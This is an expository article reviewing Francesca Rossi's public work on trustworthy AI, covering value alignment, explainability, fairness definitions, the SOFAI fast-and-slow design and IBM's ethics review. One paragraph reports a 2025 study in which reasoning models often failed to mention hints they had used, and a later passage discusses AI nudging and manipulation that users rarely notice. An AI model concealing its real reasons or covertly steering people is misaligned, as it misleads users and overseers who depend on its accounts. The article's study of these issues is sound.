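# Francesca Rossi's public talks, op-eds and interviews on trustworthy AI

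## Rossi's background and her first public arguments, 2015–2016

Francesca Rossi is a computer scientist who leads IBM's work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). From 2022 to early 2025 she was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers. Since 2015 she has argued in newspapers, policy papers, podcasts and conference talks that people will get the full benefit of AI only if they trust it, and that they should have good reason to trust it. This subject is usually called trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets stated requirements such as fairness, explainability, robustness, privacy and human oversight, so that relying on it is reasonable.

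According to a profile by IBM (2020), Rossi had been an academic for 22 years and was a full professor at the University of Padua when she took leave to spend a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. She was the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows there in 2014–15, and she traces her interest in the ethics of AI to working with people from the arts and humanities during that year. By November 2015 she also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. She joined IBM after the Radcliffe year and later formed its ethics board, which sets the company's AI rules.

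Rossi's research had been about constraints, preferences and collective decisions. In a 2019 interview with the computing society ACM, she explained that constraint reasoning is attractive because a person describes the problem and a program, called a solver, finds the best way to solve it. For a school timetable, one would write down the rooms, the teachers and the rule that nobody can be in two places at once. Preferences add wishes that the solver may trade off against each other, and computational social choice combines several people's preferences into one decision, as a vote does. Most of this belongs to symbolic AI, in which people build a system from explicit rules, concepts and logical steps. In machine learning, the other main branch of AI, a system adjusts itself to examples.

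A few more terms recur in her public work. Explainability is a system's ability to give people the reasons for its outputs. Fairness means that a system does not treat groups of people differently without justification. It has several competing mathematical definitions. A system with no record of race can still be unfair to a racial group, because other data, such as postal codes, can act as a proxy for race. Value alignment means making a system's behaviour respect the human values that matter where people use it.

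### The Washington Post op-ed

The Washington Post published Rossi's first prominent article for the general public, *How do you teach a machine to be moral?*, on 5 November 2015. Its subject was value alignment. Rossi expects people and machines to work together, and she argues that for this to be safe, machines must respect safety constraints and follow moral values and ethical principles suited to the place where they act. A machine pursuing a goal must not break these principles, even through negligence, by taking risky actions. This view of values as ruling out some ways of reaching a goal would come naturally to someone who had spent two decades working on constraints.

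Rossi expects people to find it easier to accept and trust machines that behave as ethically as they do. Ethical principles would help a machine choose its actions and explain them in terms that people understand, and shared values would make it easier for people and machines to agree or compromise on joint decisions. In her example, a group of physicians is trying to settle on a treatment for a difficult case, joined by an artificial agent that has read everything on the disease and on similar patients. The agent can help them compare the options, but to be trustworthy it has to be guided by the same values as the physicians, so that it does not pursue a cure even when that would harm the patient's well-being. Rossi later promoted this idea, using AI to help people decide instead of replacing them, as human–AI collaboration.

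Rossi's case for safety constraints is hard to dispute, but her claim about explanation depends on how the machine represents its principles. A symbolic system can cite the rule it applied, whereas one that learned its values from examples has no such rule. Rossi made much the same distinction in *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where she describes rule-based AI as explainable but usable only where designers can foresee every scenario. AI that learns from data, she writes, can handle ill-defined problems, but it is usually less explainable and always leaves a small margin of error. A difficult medical case is surely an ill-defined problem, so the assistant in her example would probably be the less explainable kind.

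The claim about agreement also seems too hopeful. Doctors who all want the patient to do well still disagree about whether to operate, because they read the evidence differently or weigh extra months of life against pain differently. An assistant with the same values would also disagree with some of them, and might be most useful when it disagreed with all of them. It is also unclear whose values the machine should share. Rossi's qualification that principles should suit the setting helps in medicine, which has professional codes, but helps less where no profession has settled the question.

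The op-ed also presented a research programme. Conn (2015), in *From the WP*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, reported that Rossi's team brought philosophers and psychologists together with AI researchers, and that she was one of 37 recipients in the institute's AI safety research programme. Conn summarised the team's aim as teaching AI to be both trustworthy and trusted by the people it would work with. The two are separate, since a persuasive but unreliable adviser may be trusted without being trustworthy. What one may call justified trust requires both, and rests on evidence about a system and its makers.

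Rossi later became warier of calling machines moral. In *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (2021), she told the journalist Marcus Baram that she does not like the term "ethical A.I.", because "technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it". Between 2015 and 2021, her emphasis shifted from the values inside the machine towards the people and organisations around it, a change already under way in 2016.

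### The European Parliament briefing

In October 2016 the European Parliament published Rossi's briefing *Artificial Intelligence: Potential Benefits and Ethical Considerations*, according to European Sources Online's *Archive*, a catalogue of EU documents. Rossi was also due to speak to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 17 October about "maximising the potential" of AI to benefit humanity. The draft programme for that event, the European Parliament's *Workshop with National Parliaments on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists her as a member of IBM Research, a professor at Padua and a signatory of the January 2015 open letter on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI.

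Rossi's affiliation with IBM matters for reading the briefing. In September 2016 the company had issued a white paper by Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research. *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* discusses trust, accountability, bias and human values in passages that recur almost word for word in the briefing, including the cash machine, the car brake and the "ethics module". On those subjects, the briefing states IBM's position. It may well state Rossi's too. She had been at the company for about a year, and her op-ed of ten months earlier already contained the idea that machines need human values to work well with people, so she may have had a hand in the white paper. It is unclear who drafted which sentence, but a legislator who took the shared passages for the view of an independent academic would have been wrong. IBM was also making the same case elsewhere.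 WRAL TechWire reported that IBM researchers, replying to a request for information from the Obama administration, chose to speak of "augmented" human intelligence and of a partnership between people and machines.

Banavar argues that people will develop the right level of trust in AI through repeated experience, as they learned to trust a cash machine to register a deposit and a car to stop when they press the brake. This is a fair description of brakes, because a driver notices at once when one fails. But someone refused a loan by a bank's software sees only that refusal, and cannot tell whether it was a mistake or whether applicants from another district fared better. For such decisions, repeated use makes individuals familiar with the software without giving them much evidence of whether its decisions are sound.

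In the more useful half of the paper, Banavar adds that trust needs a system of good practice. Before development starts, a company should define what a system is for and make sure that purpose is acceptable, with an ethics adviser taking part in product management. It should test widely in the field for ethical problems before release and keep collecting users' complaints afterwards. Algorithms should be as transparent as possible, "or at least interpretable", and Banavar recommends that every AI system come with a companion system that explains its decisions. He notes that such companions already exist in healthcare, finance and law, where regulation sets the requirements for them. Bias can enter through the training data or the algorithm, but he believes developers can manage it. He also believes AI can help remove biases from human decisions, though he offers no evidence for this.

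The op-ed addresses the question in its title by comparing two ways to give a machine values. One is to write them down as fixed rules, which allows tight control but works poorly in uncertain and changing situations. The other is to let the machine learn values by watching people, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The program may misread the behaviour, however, or learn from unrepresentative data. Banavar prefers a mixture, in which written principles come first and observation adjusts them. In medicine and finance, existing professional codes would supply the core of an "ethics module", and he envisages every AI system eventually having one adapted to the profession it serves.

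The second part of the mixture poses a problem because Banavar wants the module to keep up with professionals' *best* practice, but a program can observe only their ordinary practice, with its shortcuts and prejudices. Someone has to decide which of the observed habits are worth copying, and that is the ethical decision. The scheme leaves it to people, perhaps rightly, but Banavar does not say which people.

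Three months after the briefing, on 27 January 2017, the Legal Affairs Committee tabled the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Some of it is similar to what IBM had been saying. The committee wanted robots to complement human abilities, not replace them. It wanted the reasons behind any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life to be available in a form people can understand. It also warned several times against stifling innovation, which Banavar had called a far greater risk than AI itself.

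The differences are larger. Banavar treats law mainly as existing rules that companies comply with. The committee held that existing liability rules would fail where nobody could trace a robot's harmful act to a particular person, and it asked the European Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI and a register of advanced robots. It also proposed a "black box" in such robots to record every transaction and the logic behind it. Banavar cites studies that point to net job growth, while the committee feared that robots might take over much human work without replacing the lost jobs. The committee also regarded Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as addressed to designers, producers and operators, reasoning that nobody can convert such laws into machine code, a view that fits poorly with the idea of an ethics module in every system.

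The points of agreement are weak evidence of Rossi's influence, because a draft report existed before she was due to speak. The workshop programme lists both her talk and a presentation of the draft that afternoon by the committee's rapporteur, Mady Delvaux. The committee had also set up the European Parliament's Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to prepare for the new rules. The group had been hearing experts from many fields and met three times in 2016 before the workshop.

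### From trust to adoption to benefit

Behind the briefing lies an argument that Rossi has repeated ever since. When ACM asked her about it in January 2019, she said that without trust people would not adopt AI widely, and so would not get all its potential benefits. Her fullest early statement is the article already mentioned, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which she wrote for the 2018–19 volume of Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

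1. AI can bring large benefits to science, the economy and human well-being.
2. People will get these benefits in full only if AI comes into wide use.
3. AI will not come into wide use unless people trust it. *(Empirical, and the premise on which the argument turns.)*
4. People will not trust AI unless it is fair, explainable and aligned with human values, and unless its producers are open about their data and design choices. *(Also empirical.)*
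5. So anyone who wants the full benefits has reason to build AI of this kind and to be open about it.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The first is a forecast that few people in the debate reject outright, and the second is close to common sense. The third is a claim about behaviour, and the article's evidence for it is thin. Rossi cites a 2018 study by IBM's own Institute for Business Value, in which 82 percent of enterprises were considering AI or moving ahead with it. Of those companies, 60 percent feared liability and 63 percent said they lacked the skills. A lack of skills has nothing to do with trust. Fear of liability is more relevant, but these companies were considering or adopting AI despite it, which if anything counts against the premise. The study also covers companies rather than the public. AI can spread among people who distrust it, because a job applicant, for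 example, does not choose whether the employer screens applications by computer. Surveys that ask the same people about both trust and use would be a better test.

The fourth premise has a different weakness. People often trust things they know little about, because a product is convenient or a brand is familiar. If they will trust AI that is neither fair nor explainable, a company that cares only about adoption can skip the work of making it so and spend the money on advertising. The argument gives companies a reason to win trust, but it gives them a reason to deserve it only to the extent that people can tell the difference. A single user can't do that for many of the properties on Rossi's list, especially fairness.

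Much of the article describes ways to make these properties visible, and can be read as an answer to this problem. Rossi lists seven sets of high-level principles, including those of IBM, Google and the World Economic Forum, and says it is time to put such principles into practice. Her main example is an insurance company looking for unintended bias in the software it uses to detect fraudulent claims. With the right tools, the company could compare expected and actual approval rates, see why a claim was denied and how confident the system was, and get suggestions for further data that would reduce the bias. She also describes an AI "factsheet" on which developers would record their design decisions, training data and handling of bias.

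These proposals are practical, and a factsheet in particular would give a buyer something to check, but they still require judgement. More data can correct an unbalanced sample, but Rossi herself says that bias gets into a model in many other ways and that someone must choose the notion of fairness that suits the case. The tools she names (the OpenScale platform, the AI Fairness 360 toolkit and the factsheet proposal) are also IBM's, and IBM had a commercial interest in persuading companies that trust was the obstacle and that software could help remove it. That does not make them bad tools, and the fairness toolkit is open to anyone.

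By then she had gone further on law than the 2016 IBM paper, endorsing "hard laws" alongside standards, good practice and incentives. She also points to a white paper she co-wrote for the AI4People project, whose recommendations to EU policymakers include auditing mechanisms, redress procedures, measures of a system's trustworthiness, and a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI to protect the public. This agency resembles the one the Legal Affairs Committee had asked for in 2017. It would also do more for the fourth premise than the bias tools do, because an outside inspector can see patterns across thousands of loan or insurance decisions that an applicant with one refusal cannot.

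## The 2022 Carnegie Council interview on explanation, values and human decisions

Factsheets and bias tools are most useful when someone can find out why a system decided as it did. Rossi gave her most detailed public account of how hard that is in *Can You Code Gut Feeling?*, a podcast published by the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs on 23 February 2022. She spoke to Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow at the Council, about explanation, giving machines values, and her own research on how people and machines decide.

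### Explanations and their readers

Rossi says the AI system itself has to explain its recommendation, so it needs some notion of cause, because something has to make that recommendation the right one. Systems that learn from data mostly lack this notion. They can offer partial substitutes, such as pointing to similar earlier cases, but these are based on correlation.

Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and outputs the explanation that the bank also refused most earlier applicants who had recently moved house. The applicant may want to know what in the application led to the refusal. An engineer can find out by changing one entry at a time and rerunning the program, without any theory of how the world works. Whether moving house makes people less likely to repay is a separate question, and answering it requires knowledge of causes. Rossi does not separate these two questions.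 An applicant who wants to contest the decision mostly needs to know which entries led to it, while a bank that wants to know whether its program makes sense needs to know whether moving house affects repayment.

Rossi also points out that a doctor, a nurse, a patient and an auditor need explanations in different terms and with different amounts of detail, and that these explanations must not contradict each other. All of these people also need training so that they do not mistake correlation for causation.

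Language models now seem to do part of this easily. A chatbot will explain a diagnosis one way to a doctor and another way to the patient, and reasoning models write out steps before they answer, but those steps may not be the real reasons for the answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by adding hints about the answer to exam-style questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so about 39 percent of the time. The written steps still have some value, because a model can easily leave out a hint but probably has to write out a long calculation to complete it. But a patient reading a fluent explanation cannot tell whether it includes the factor that decided the answer, and training in how to read explanations would not fix that.

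### Rules, data and values

Rossi uses loans to show why some AI decisions are hard to explain. A machine-learning system would tune its parameters on many past applications labelled with the correct decision, while a symbolic one would follow written steps, like a cake recipe. She thinks nobody can write a recipe for loans that is as accurate as a system trained on data, and that recipes are hopeless for recognising images. But with a trained system, a refused applicant who asks why gets no answer: "There are a million parameters in the neural net. Who knows?" Recipes suit fields where experts know a lot but have few records. They can also convey a new concept with very little information. For example, someone who knows what a horse is can recognise a zebra after being told only about the stripes.

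The contrast is overstated for loans. Lenders have long used scorecards that add up points for things like income and debt. A computer can work out the points from past loans, and a clerk can still read the result. The trade-off is much steeper for images and free text. The zebra example is also dated. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), an overview of her main research project, Rossi and eight colleagues acknowledge that language models can adapt to new tasks after a few examples.

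Her claim about values has held up better. She doubts that a machine can get values from data alone or from rules alone. Rules are too brittle and incomplete, and data will lack some rule so obvious that it never shows up. For instance, care home staff don't leave a resident outdoors overnight to free a bed, so the home's records contain no such case, and a program that learns only from those records cannot learn that it is forbidden. IBM had recommended combining data and rules in 2016, but she gives a clearer reason for doing so.

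Leading developers have taken roughly this approach. Anthropic trains Claude with written principles that it calls a constitution. In the method it published in 2022, a model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers and then to compare pairs of answers. Those comparisons become feedback for further training. The longer constitution of January 2026 gives reasons for most of its principles and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety rules so that they can apply the rules while working out an answer. It also trains these models on feedback.

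All this supports Rossi's view that neither rules nor learning from data is enough alone, but combining them gives her less than she wanted. In the interview she complains that it is hard to put explicit boundaries on a system that only learns from data. The rules in a constitution are explicit, but a learned system interprets them, so training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to a prohibition. The combination also doesn't restore the visible steps of a rule-based system.

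### Fast and slow solvers

Rossi's own project combines the two approaches differently. It borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* divides human thought into System 1, which is quick, intuitive and mostly unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and careful. Rossi says that, very roughly, machine learning could play the part of System 1 and symbolic AI that of System 2. She and her colleagues call the design SOFAI, for Slow and Fast AI. As their 2025 overview describes it, the design works like this:

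1. A fast solver, which relies on past experience, answers every problem first and attaches a level of confidence.
2. A controller checks whether the answer is good enough, given that confidence, the solver's record and a preset threshold. If it is, or if there is no time for anything else, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise the controller weighs the improvement it expects from a slow solver against the extra time. Where only a fully correct answer will do, it skips this comparison and calls the slow solver if time allows.
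4. The slow solver reasons through the problem, and its answer replaces the first one.

The researchers call the controller "metacognitive", after the human ability to think about one's own thinking. Between problems, it stores results for the fast solver to use. It can also rework old problems with the slow solver alone, and if that gives better results, it calls the slow solver more readily in future.

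In the interview, Rossi says such a machine learns skills much as people do, relying on slow reasoning at first and on experience later. She probably had in mind the experiment in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), which had come out a month earlier. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Rossi co-wrote, gave a fuller, peer-reviewed account.

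The task is to cross a grid to a goal whose position the program does not know. Each move costs 4 points and each broken constraint, such as entering a forbidden square, costs 50. Reaching the goal earns 10. The fast solver picks the move that has paid best so far. The slow solver compares the possible moves repeatedly, switching its attention between avoiding penalties and keeping the route short, until one move is far enough ahead. (It is hardly a recipe in Rossi's sense, since its estimates come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.) The researchers ran 500 journeys on each of ten random grids, with five versions of the fast solver that differed in how often they moved at random. The combination did best with the version that made a quarter of its moves at random:

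| | Time per journey (milliseconds) | Average score | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −452.6 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 | −208.1 | 11.5 |
| Combination | 69.6 | −121.5 | 9.4 |

The system also showed skill learning. With a fast solver that never moved at random, it switched between the fast and slow solvers for about 150 journeys and then relied mainly on the fast one. It kept using mostly the slow solver when the fast one always moved at random, as one would hope.

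The experiment is good evidence that the design saves time, but weak evidence that it makes better decisions. In an appendix, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report further runs on a newer computer, covering 60 combinations of settings. The slow solver alone had the better average score in 59 of them, though sometimes by very little. With settings close to those in the table, the slow solver scored −157.7 and took 101 milliseconds, while the combined design scored −195.7 and took 34.

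Results from planning are also mixed. Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, applied the design to problems where a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The 2025 overview gives results for 600 such problems, with a small language model as the fast solver. The model alone produced correct plans for 71 percent, a classical planner called FastDownward for 76 percent, and the two together for 84 percent. Another classical planner, LPG, solved every problem alone in well under a second on average. Adding the language model to LPG raised the share of plans that were the shortest possible from 46 to 76 percent, but took almost four times as long.

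The project has since used language models in both roles. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used IBM's Granite model as the fast solver and a small version of DeepSeek R1 as the slow one. The controller tests each answer from the fast model and sends back the specific errors, for up to 15 rounds, before turning to the slow model. The system fixed 70 percent of faulty Python programs and 73 percent of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37 and 40 percent for the slow model alone. It also solved 42 percent of puzzles that involved colouring a network of 25 points so that no two linked points matched, compared with 2 percent for the slow model alone.

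These gaps are large, but the comparison was uneven. The fast model could try repeatedly and, when its program failed, received a test case that the program had failed. The slow model, run on its own, got no such help, and a fairer comparison would have given it the same feedback. Both models were also far smaller than the leading ones of the time. The experiment does show that a reliable checker can make a weak model much more useful. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), working without Rossi, also rely on a checker in their robotics paper *Dual Process Motion Planning*. Their system accepts a neural network's quick path only if a check confirms that it reaches the goal without a collision.

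Rossi wants to use such checks for values as well. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article for IBM, Brodsky describes her proposal to place evaluators between a language model and its user. They would compare each answer with a company's policies or ethical standards and have the model produce a better one where necessary. Different countries could have different evaluators, and the model would not need retraining when a rule changed. An auditor could also trace which solver produced each answer.

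This would supply some of the explicit boundaries that training on a constitution does not, but only for rules that a program can check. A program can easily check the solution to a colouring puzzle or test whether a reply contains an account number. To judge whether a reply treats a grieving customer decently, the evaluator would probably have to be another language model, with weaknesses of its own. The audit trail is also limited, because an applicant who learns that the fast solver rejected their loan application would still not know why.

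### Warning people against haste

The project's other aim is to help people with their own decisions. Rossi imagines a machine that can use knowledge of how people think to warn someone who is about to follow a gut feeling when the decision calls for care. People use intuition when a problem feels easy, she says, and switch to careful thought when it feels harder. But when there is too much data and too many criteria, they simplify the problem and fall back on intuition. A machine that can handle the data would be most useful in those cases, especially when the decision greatly affects other people.

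*Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023), also co-written by Rossi, turned the idea into a design. A nudge steers people without taking any option away. To encourage careful thought, the machine waits for the person's first decision and then shows its own recommendation, so that the person has to compare the two. To make people consider how sure they are, it waits and then asks whether they want to see the recommendation. Another nudge does the opposite of what Rossi described to Kaspersen. The machine shows its recommendation at once, leaving no time for independent thought, and relies on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

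The choice depends on the machine's confidence and on whether the machine or the person has the better record with similar problems. If the person has the better record and the machine's confidence is low, the person decides alone. If the machine has the better record, it uses the anchoring nudge at medium confidence and decides alone at high confidence, while the person watches. Ganapini and colleagues say that designers could rule out letting the machine decide alone where the risks are too great. The option still fits poorly with Rossi's case for human–AI collaboration, which she repeats in the interview.

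Nudging may also weaken the judgement it should support. People learn to make decisions through practice, and this scheme gives the least practice to those with the worst records. The researchers count human learning among the values they want to protect, and they expect people to learn by watching the machine. That may work for some tasks, but few people learn to drive just by watching someone else. FBK Magazine's *Slow, Fast, and Lightning-Fast Thinking* (2025) raises the wider worry that AI could become a substitute for human skills, and recommends "AI literacy", which includes critical awareness as well as technical knowledge.

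The researchers' defence is that people can always opt out, but they concede that people rarely recognise the full influence of a nudge, and people cannot opt out of an influence they have not noticed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an experiment with 233 people on financial and emotional decisions, gives this worry some support. In one comparison, only 29 percent of those who used an agent equipped with manipulation strategies reported signs of influence. Rossi's machine would be designed to help, so the result does not show that its nudges would do harm. It does suggest that many users would not notice if someone retuned the machine to serve the company that runs it.

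Ganapini and colleagues sensibly propose measuring how well people decide alone before and after working with the system for a while. They had not yet done this in 2023. Rossi's original idea, a warning to slow down, looks safer than the anchoring nudge because it prompts people to think more. But someone who always gets a warning may stop watching for haste.

### Trust as a means

Kaspersen also asked Rossi about a remark by the European Commissioner Margrethe Vestager that trust in AI is "a must". Rossi agreed, but said she sees trust as a means to a future in which AI supports human values and improves people's lives. She added that people need a reason to trust "that entity or that technology", which is why explainability and transparency matter, and she accepted Kaspersen's phrase "evidence-based trust". This position improves on her argument that trust leads to adoption and adoption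 to benefit. Under that argument, any trust would be enough as long as people used AI, but misplaced trust works against the goal of AI that supports human values.

In *In AI We Trust*, the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) argues that machines are not something people can trust. He criticises the European expert group that included Rossi and promoted the term "trustworthy AI". Ryan says that trusting someone involves having confidence in them, believing they are competent and being vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet these conditions, but trust also requires that the other party could betray us and that we expect them to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. A lift that breaks down disappoints people but doesn't betray them. Because AI has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility, Ryan argues that people can only rely on it. Some philosophers hold that trust is just a rational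 prediction of what someone will do, but Ryan replies that this is only reliance. In an example he borrows, women can rely on a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions, but they have no reason to trust him.

Rossi's condition does not answer this objection, because trust that rests entirely on evidence of performance is what Ryan calls reliance. The distinction matters little for the machines themselves, since Rossi's demands for explanation and robustness still hold if "trust" is replaced with "rely on". Ryan's more practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. Rossi and Ryan are closer here than they seem, because much of the trust Rossi talks about is the trust of clients and the public in a company like IBM, and Ryan accepts that organisations and the people in them can be trusted.

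But the example of the sexist employer also applies to companies. If a company makes its AI fair only to get people to adopt it, customers can rely on it only as long as fairness is profitable. They can't learn from its past products what it will do once that changes. They would need either to know its motives, which outsiders rarely can, or to have laws that require it to stay fair whatever its motives are.

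## The 2025 IEEE Spectrum article on fairness and company review

Rossi's op-ed *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* appeared on 27 April 2025 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering society IEEE. In it, she recalls an IBM team that thought its project was free of bias because it had left out race and gender. The team had overlooked proxies for them, such as postal codes.

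### Competing definitions of fairness

An invented example shows how a proxy works. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. 80 of the applicants from A and 20 of those from B live in the same postal area. If the bank's program approves everyone from that area and no one else, it approves 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, although it has no record of anyone's group. Deleting the postal code may not help much, because an applicant's school or employer can carry similar information. Not collecting group information also makes the bias harder to detect, because finding the gap requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

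A gap in approval rates is not always unfair, however. Suppose that 60 people in A and 30 in B would repay, and that the bank could identify them. Approving exactly those 90 people satisfies equal opportunity, a definition of fairness that the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. It requires that, among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan, and here all of them do. But the bank approves 60 percent of A and only 30 percent of B, which violates demographic parity, another common definition that requires equal approval rates. The table shows two of several ways the bank could equalise the rates, assuming that it always approves people who would repay before those who wouldn't.

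| Whom the bank approves | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers refused | Loans not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 from each group | 45 | 45 | 15, all in A | 15, all in B |
| 60 from each group | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30, all in B |

The last option satisfies both definitions but results in 30 bad loans, which hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. Neither mathematics nor software can determine which row is fairest, although software can calculate the gaps. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit contains 70 fairness metrics, according to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), and someone still has to choose among them. Rossi had similarly said in the 2022 Carnegie Council interview that no tool can fully automate bias testing, because a person has to think about which variables might be proxies.

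In the op-ed she says that the people affected must help choose the definition. The example supports her, because each option disadvantages different people. Applicants from B may also know things that are missing from the data, for instance that they repay less often because earlier lenders charged them more. Equal opportunity takes the repayment figures as given, and a real bank has these figures only for people it has already lent to.

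Consultation has limits, though. Groups A and B may well prefer different rows of the table, and then somebody has to overrule one of them. IBM also sells mainly to other companies, so its engineers are more likely to meet the bank than the applicants. Rossi's view of fairness depends on consultation, but by her own account the field does it poorly. On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), she agreed that the communities affected by AI usually have too little voice. She had heard about surveys of doctors and patients at a recent conference on AI ethics, but the patients were not there.

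### How IBM reviews projects

The review process that Rossi describes in the op-ed grew out of a discussion group. Baram reported in Fortune that when Rossi joined IBM in 2015, she gathered 40 colleagues to talk about the ethics of AI. Green and Lim credit this group with IBM's 2016 white paper on trust. Passages from the paper recur in Rossi's European Parliament briefing, so she probably helped to shape them. In the paper, IBM committed to setting up an ethics board. Rossi told ACM ByteCast that the board at first only coordinated and discussed, and that the company gave it the power to make decisions a few years later. IBM dates the board to 2019 and now calls it the IBM Responsible Technology Board.

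Rossi co-chaired it with the company's chief privacy officer when she spoke to the Carnegie Council. The other members were the most senior people in each division, so that they could go back and carry out what the board had decided. She described the review of a project as follows:

1. A team that wants to sell a client something with a possible ethical risk talks to its division's "focal point", an employee who represents the board there.
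2. The focal point acts as a first filter and passes the project on if the risk seems high enough.
3. The board approves the project, approves it with limits on use written into the client's contract, or refuses it. It may refuse because the technology is not good enough, because the use is wrong or because the client does not share IBM's values.

A later account by IBM (2024), *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board*, adds that reviewers look at the data behind the system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. In a passage of the op-ed that Currier (2025) reposted on a blog, Rossi likewise writes that the review goes beyond properties such as fairness and privacy, because deployment "can either respect human dignity and agency or undermine it".

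The limits written into contracts are probably the most useful part of this process, since they let IBM sell a system for one purpose while forbidding another. They only work if somebody checks what the client does afterwards, and Rossi did not explain how IBM does that. The first filter is also weak, because the focal point works in the division that wants the sale, and the board may never hear of a project that this person thinks harmless. An outside adviser would understand the project less well and have less power to change it, but could still be useful as a second reader. IBM has chosen not to have an external advisory board because, Rossi said, it prefers to work with many outside organisations instead of a few fixed advisers. Those organisations can comment on IBM's policies, but they are unlikely to see a particular contract before IBM signs it.

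She also told ACM ByteCast that IBM applies the same principles, risk assessments and bias thresholds worldwide, even where local law doesn't require them. She had given Baram a commercial reason for going beyond the law when she said that a company should not do something legal if it would damage its clients' trust. A worldwide standard protects people in countries with weak laws. It is harder to reconcile with letting affected people help choose the definition of fairness, because a threshold for the gap in approval rates is of little use to a community that has chosen equal opportunity. IBM could avoid the conflict by requiring every team to follow the same procedure for consultation and testing while leaving the choice of metric open.

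### Ethics washing and what outsiders can verify

In the Carnegie Council interview, Kaspersen asked Rossi whether she worried about "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look good or hold off regulation without changing what one does. Rossi answered that people first became aware of the problems around 2015 and had produced more than a hundred sets of principles by 2018. Policies came next, she said, followed by working processes, standards and laws. On ACM ByteCast she shortened this to awareness, principles and practice, and said that developers need something more concrete than principles.

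That is a fair history of the field, but it does not show that any given company means what it says, since a company can also set up a review process for show. Still, a process is easier to test than a principle because it produces decisions, and a company can publish how many projects its board examined, changed and refused. IBM's five-year account gives no such numbers. It does report that more than 600 suppliers had received training in technology ethics by the end of 2023, but that figure measures effort and is weak evidence of results.

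The World Economic Forum also wrote an outside case study, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, in which IBM is a partner, calls it independent. Neither institution belongs to IBM, but the study's stated purpose is to encourage other organisations to adopt such methods, and IBM works on several of the Forum's AI projects. The writers must also have relied on IBM for much of what they learned about its internal workings, because little about training courses and focal points is visible from outside. In their article about the study, Green and Lim describe IBM's committees, courses and toolkits in some detail. They mention no refused project, and they leave the measurement of successes and failures to the future.

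The toolkits are the part that anyone can check, because IBM has published the code. A programmer can download AI Fairness 360 and see whether it finds the gap in the loan example, but that doesn't show whether IBM ran it on a particular client's system. In *Responsible Use of Technology*, a summary of the case study, Ganapini (2021) praises IBM but concludes that companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight, clear laws and an informed public. She discloses that she was working with Rossi's team at the time, which gives more weight to her call for independent audits.

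### The promise on facial recognition

Ganapini cited IBM's willingness to rethink facial recognition as an example of its commitment. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to the US Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. He added that IBM opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

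Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office, the ministry for policing and immigration. The journalist Mark Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation with The Verge, that the company would build a national platform for matching biometric data. The work was to start with fingerprints, go on to faces for immigration purposes and end with facial matching for the police. WRAL TechWire (2023) carried a report that IBM would take over an existing platform built by Fujitsu and create new search capabilities for it. IBM had made a similar deal earlier. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, the company agreed within months of Krishna's letter to supply a system through which British police could search for biometric matches.

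IBM told Wilding that the 2023 contract was consistent with its promise. A spokesman said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects by comparing them with stored fingerprints and photographs. He said it is not a tool of mass surveillance because it cannot take in video, which officers would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no system that compares one face with a whole database is compatible with human rights law.

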